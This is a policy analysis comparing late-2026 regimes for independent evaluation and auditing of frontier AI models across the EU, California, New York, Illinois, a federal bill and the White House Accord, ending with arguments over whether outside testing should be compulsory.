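The code has two exceptions. A company can go without outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a suitable earlier model, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search. In either case, it has to justify going without them in the safety report it sends to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

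The exception for similar models makes sense for a minor update, but the developer makes the comparison itself. If it judged each of ten small updates to be about as safe as the previous model, the tenth could be far more capable than the last model an outsider tested. The other exception made sense when few evaluators existed, but a company could abuse it by offering terms that good evaluators refuse.

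*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code, X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta didn't sign. Meta still has to obey the act, but it can try to show compliance in another way and could argue that its own tests are enough.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself if the company's information is inadequate, and order corrections. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU and fine the company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes the evaluation power as covering models before release. But the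 AI Office does not routinely evaluate each model before launch. It needs grounds to open an evaluation, such as insufficient answers from the company or signs of a systemic risk.

The office first used its new powers on 29 August, when it sent developers formal requests for information. One set of requests covered safety, including independent external evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Vice-President Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they include developers of some of the most advanced models. Developers can be fined for incorrect or misleading answers, so a company that relied on one of the code's exceptions now has a reason to make sure its justification is sound.

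The unit that would evaluate models has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A panel of 60 independent experts supports the wider enforcement work. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that wants the powers used early, told Soares that regulators should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models, which the unit's small size may force them to do anyway. A large fine would also be politically difficult, because President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced a penalty for Google under a different law.

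The AI Act's rules on bias mostly concern high-risk systems such as hiring tools, and companies don't have to follow them until December 2027. The EU's ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexually explicit images of people without their consent, took effect earlier, on 2 December 2026.

### California, New York and Illinois

Congress has not passed a law on frontier models, so three states have written their own. California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The main requirements apply to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn more than $500 million a year. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risk, describe each new frontier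 model when they release it, and report serious incidents to the state.

Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* explains that the laws reach well beyond the three states because they apply to any such developer whose models people there can use. The threshold is a weaker point because it is ten times the EU's and because computing power is an unreliable measure of ability. A developer that trains more efficiently can build a stronger model below the threshold.

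| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, later amended | July 2026 |
| In effect | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Outside check | None required | None required | Yearly independent audit |
| Highest civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

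SB 53 requires a large developer to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators helped assess a new model. A company that used none can comply by saying so. The disclosure is still useful because customers and journalists can then ask why the company used no outside evaluators.

Sources disagree on whether New York requires an audit. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reported that the state requires a single audit, when a company first grows large enough to fall under its law. The law firm Latham & Watkins finds no equivalent to Illinois's audit requirement in New York's law or in the other older state law. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that advocates pushed for an audit requirement in both of those states and failed.

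In Illinois, the independent auditor will check whether the company follows its own safety framework. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, the company publishes a redacted summary, and the full report goes to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. This is an audit of the company's controls, so a company with a weak framework can pass easily.

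The Illinois law could still lead indirectly to more outside testing. It requires a company's framework to cover third-party evaluations. If a company writes that independent testers will examine each model for two weeks before release, the auditor can check whether they did. The law also bans false statements about compliance with the framework. The drawback is that a company can be held only to the promises it makes, so its lawyers may advise it to promise less.

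The American state penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $3 million in about half an hour. Under the EU's formula, a company with €50 billion in turnover could face a fine of €1.5 billion. In the American states, bad publicity and the risk of lawsuits will probably do more than the fines to encourage compliance.

### California's rules for auditors

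Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and a companion law, AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes a two-level system.

From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells audits of compliance with state AI law must register with the state. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or take a job where a financial or business interest would impair their objectivity. They also may not assign an audit to anyone who was responsible for its subject at the audited company within the previous 12 months. Each audit report must describe its limitations.

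The level above that is voluntary and involves "independent verification organisations", which must show the state that they have expertise in assessing the risks of AI models. A company can pay such an organisation at market rates but can't make the payment depend on the result. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, though the company still chooses its auditor.

Neither law requires developers to use either kind of auditor. SB 813 instead offers a modest incentive. If someone sues a company over harm from an AI model, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The phrase is vague, so courts will have to decide how much an audit of controls helps a company whose model caused the harm.

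Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered officials to implement them faster. They must publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and open the register by 1 December 2027. He also asked a panel of four experts to recommend stronger rules.

The panel's proposals, released on 18 November, would have California set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The testing would examine the model as well as the company. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state would license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. METR's Rif Saurous had told a state Senate hearing the month before that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good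 relationships" with AI companies. Officials could also order a shutdown in an emergency.

These are recommendations, and lawmakers can't introduce bills until they return on 7 December. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised quick action on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but he didn't mention independent testing in his statement to CalMatters.

The panel considered only catastrophic risk, which California law defines as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in losses. It left out discrimination and threats to children. Its members argue that training auditors to test for catastrophes will make it easier to test for other harms later. That seems doubtful for bias, because testing for it takes different skills, more languages and more data. California has addressed threats to children more directly with SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10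 September. The law requires operators of companion chatbots to get independent child-safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would create a national version of the state laws. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with five original co-sponsors, including the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan. Its requirements would increase with a developer's size and include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

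The government would license competing verification organisations, which would judge whether a company had adequately reduced its catastrophic risks. This goes further than the Illinois audit, which checks only whether the company kept to its own rules. The bill does not prescribe test methods, and the government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proved unreliable. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has promoted this model, supports the bill. It also wants the government to be able to make companies fix known gaps early, not only when a catastrophe is imminent.

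Trahan's office says the bill would move the frontier-safety rules of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level. Illinois's audit requirement could therefore end before the first audit takes place.

The bill's prospects are poor for now. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that in September it was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says the shape of any new AI legislation is still unclear.

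### The White House Accord

The Trump administration has favored promises over laws. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon, which made the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

In the four-point AI accord signed by Trump and industry leaders, each company promises internal controls over its models in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and an internal team to check those controls. Each company also promises to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who will assess whether the controls work as intended, and to have a committee of independent directors oversee all of this. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces the wording.

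The outsider's task is again to check controls, which an evaluator such as METR might do by testing the models and an accounting firm by reading logs. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or test method. The accord also does not require anyone to publish the findings, and it sets no penalty. The signatories accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" in time. They also plan to meet regularly to set standards, which carries antitrust risk. According to Crowell & Moring, plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits accusing AI companies of coordinating to slow development.

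On 3 December, officials met the companies and set dates, which CNA reported from a White House statement.

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor. It is also to announce a process for controls that keep models from getting into other systems unexpectedly.
- By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

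The order is a little odd, since the auditors come a month before the minimum standards. There is no published date for a first audit report. Anthropic and OpenAI already have outside evaluators, and it is unclear whether those arrangements count or whether each company needs someone new. For companies that have announced no such arrangement, even a requirement just to hire someone could be a real change.

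### The frameworks compared

The table covers the main instruments as they stood on 5 December 2026, including several discussed in earlier sections. "Harmful content" means harmful material that a model itself produces.

| Framework | Binding force | Outside tester | Timing | Publication | Bias and harmful content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, most capable models | Law; the code is voluntary | Independent evaluators under the code, with two exceptions | Before release, then monitoring | Report to the AI Office; public summary where needed | Partly: manipulation and fundamental rights |
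| China's generative AI standard | Needed for public launch | Optional; regulator reviews the assessment | Before launch and after major changes | Report goes to the regulator | Both, in detail |
| California SB 53; New York RAISE Act | Law (New York's from 2027) | None required | At each release | Framework and release report | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law (audits from 2028) | Auditor of the company's controls | Yearly | Redacted summary | No |
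| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Binding on auditors only | Auditor of controls, if a company wants one | Any time | Verifiers report yearly to the state | Only where another state law covers them |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Licensed verifiers | Ongoing | Information about models | No |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Auditor or evaluator of controls | During training and deployment | No duty | No |
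| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary | NSA and other agencies | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Framework withheld | No |
| CAISI agreements | Voluntary | CAISI | Before and after release | No duty | No |
| NIST AI RMF and Generative AI Profile | Voluntary | Suggested; in-house reviewers can be enough | Before release and regularly afterwards | No duty | Both |
| Seoul commitments | Voluntary | "As appropriate" | Throughout a model's life | Risk thresholds | No |

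Apart from China's standard, the frameworks that cover bias and harmful content in the most detail require the least involvement from outsiders. Lawmakers who want mandatory checks have focused on catastrophes, which the parties can agree on more easily. As a result, a company could comply with all three state laws and the accord without any outsider checking how its model treats women or speakers of Vietnamese.

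### Should outside testing be compulsory?

Supporters of compulsory checks often begin with the conflict of interest companies have in checking themselves. "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework," said Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. This is a reason to involve outsiders, which the White House Accord also provides for. Whether the checks should be compulsory depends on which companies would otherwise opt out, and when.

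An earlier panel that Newsom convened made that case in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Jackson (2025) reports in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say* that the panel found developers don't always volunteer information about their data, security and pre-deployment testing. A legal duty would give every company a reason to improve before evaluators arrive. The panel also argued that outside evaluators are often more diverse than the staff of California's technology companies, and so better represent the groups most exposed to AI bias.

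Events since then have strengthened the argument about opting out. Even Anthropic, which tests more openly than most of its rivals, declined to give UK AISI one of its most capable models in September 2026. It may have had good reasons, but it didn't need any because the scheme is voluntary.

The main argument against testing requirements is that they might endanger the American lead over China. Trump gave this reason in May for dropping the first version of his testing order, Fortune reported. In the order he signed in June, printed in the Federal Register, he refuses to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". The worry is reasonable if testing holds up every release for months, but a yearly audit like the one in Illinois doesn't delay any release.

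Competition among companies is another reason for a common rule. When testing is voluntary, a careful company that waits three weeks for testers loses ground to a rival that skips them. A compulsory rule makes everyone selling in that market wait, including a Chinese company with American customers. Like Britain's image tests, though, it wouldn't reach an open model that someone abroad posts online.

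TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected to Illinois's bill because auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". The need for such judgments is the most serious practical problem with compulsory checks. With methods as unsettled as Cotra describes, an auditor required by law to certify safety would have to guess. The objection is weaker against the law Illinois passed, under which the auditor mainly checks whether a company followed its own written framework. Lawmakers could also require outside testing without requiring a verdict, by setting a minimum time and level of access, letting the tester publish its findings, and leaving the release decision to the company.

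Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, thinks that perfect rules would soon be out of date and that competing verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes" would adapt faster. Catastrophes are too rare to show which verifiers are bad, though the flexibility is attractive. Suppose a careless verifier approves five models, each with a 2% chance a year of causing a disaster. The chance of no disaster is about 90% in a given year (0.98 to the power of 5) and about 60% over five years. The careless verifier would probably also be cheaper and more popular than its stricter competitors. The government would need safeguards like those in the Gujarat pollution experiment, including assigning the verifiers itself, which California's panel also suggests.

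Anthropic and OpenAI would both have to comply with the Illinois law, and both supported it. OpenAI called it one of the strongest in the country. Both companies already work with outside evaluators, so a compulsory audit would cost them less than a rival starting from nothing. Their support may still be sincere, but a yearly audit of their own frameworks is much easier to accept than a test that could delay a release.

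Compulsory testing would also need many more testers, since the same few groups now work for Anthropic, OpenAI and government bodies. MultiState estimates that the Illinois law leaves about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. If a law took effect before other groups had learned to test frontier models, it could push companies towards audit firms that have never tested one.
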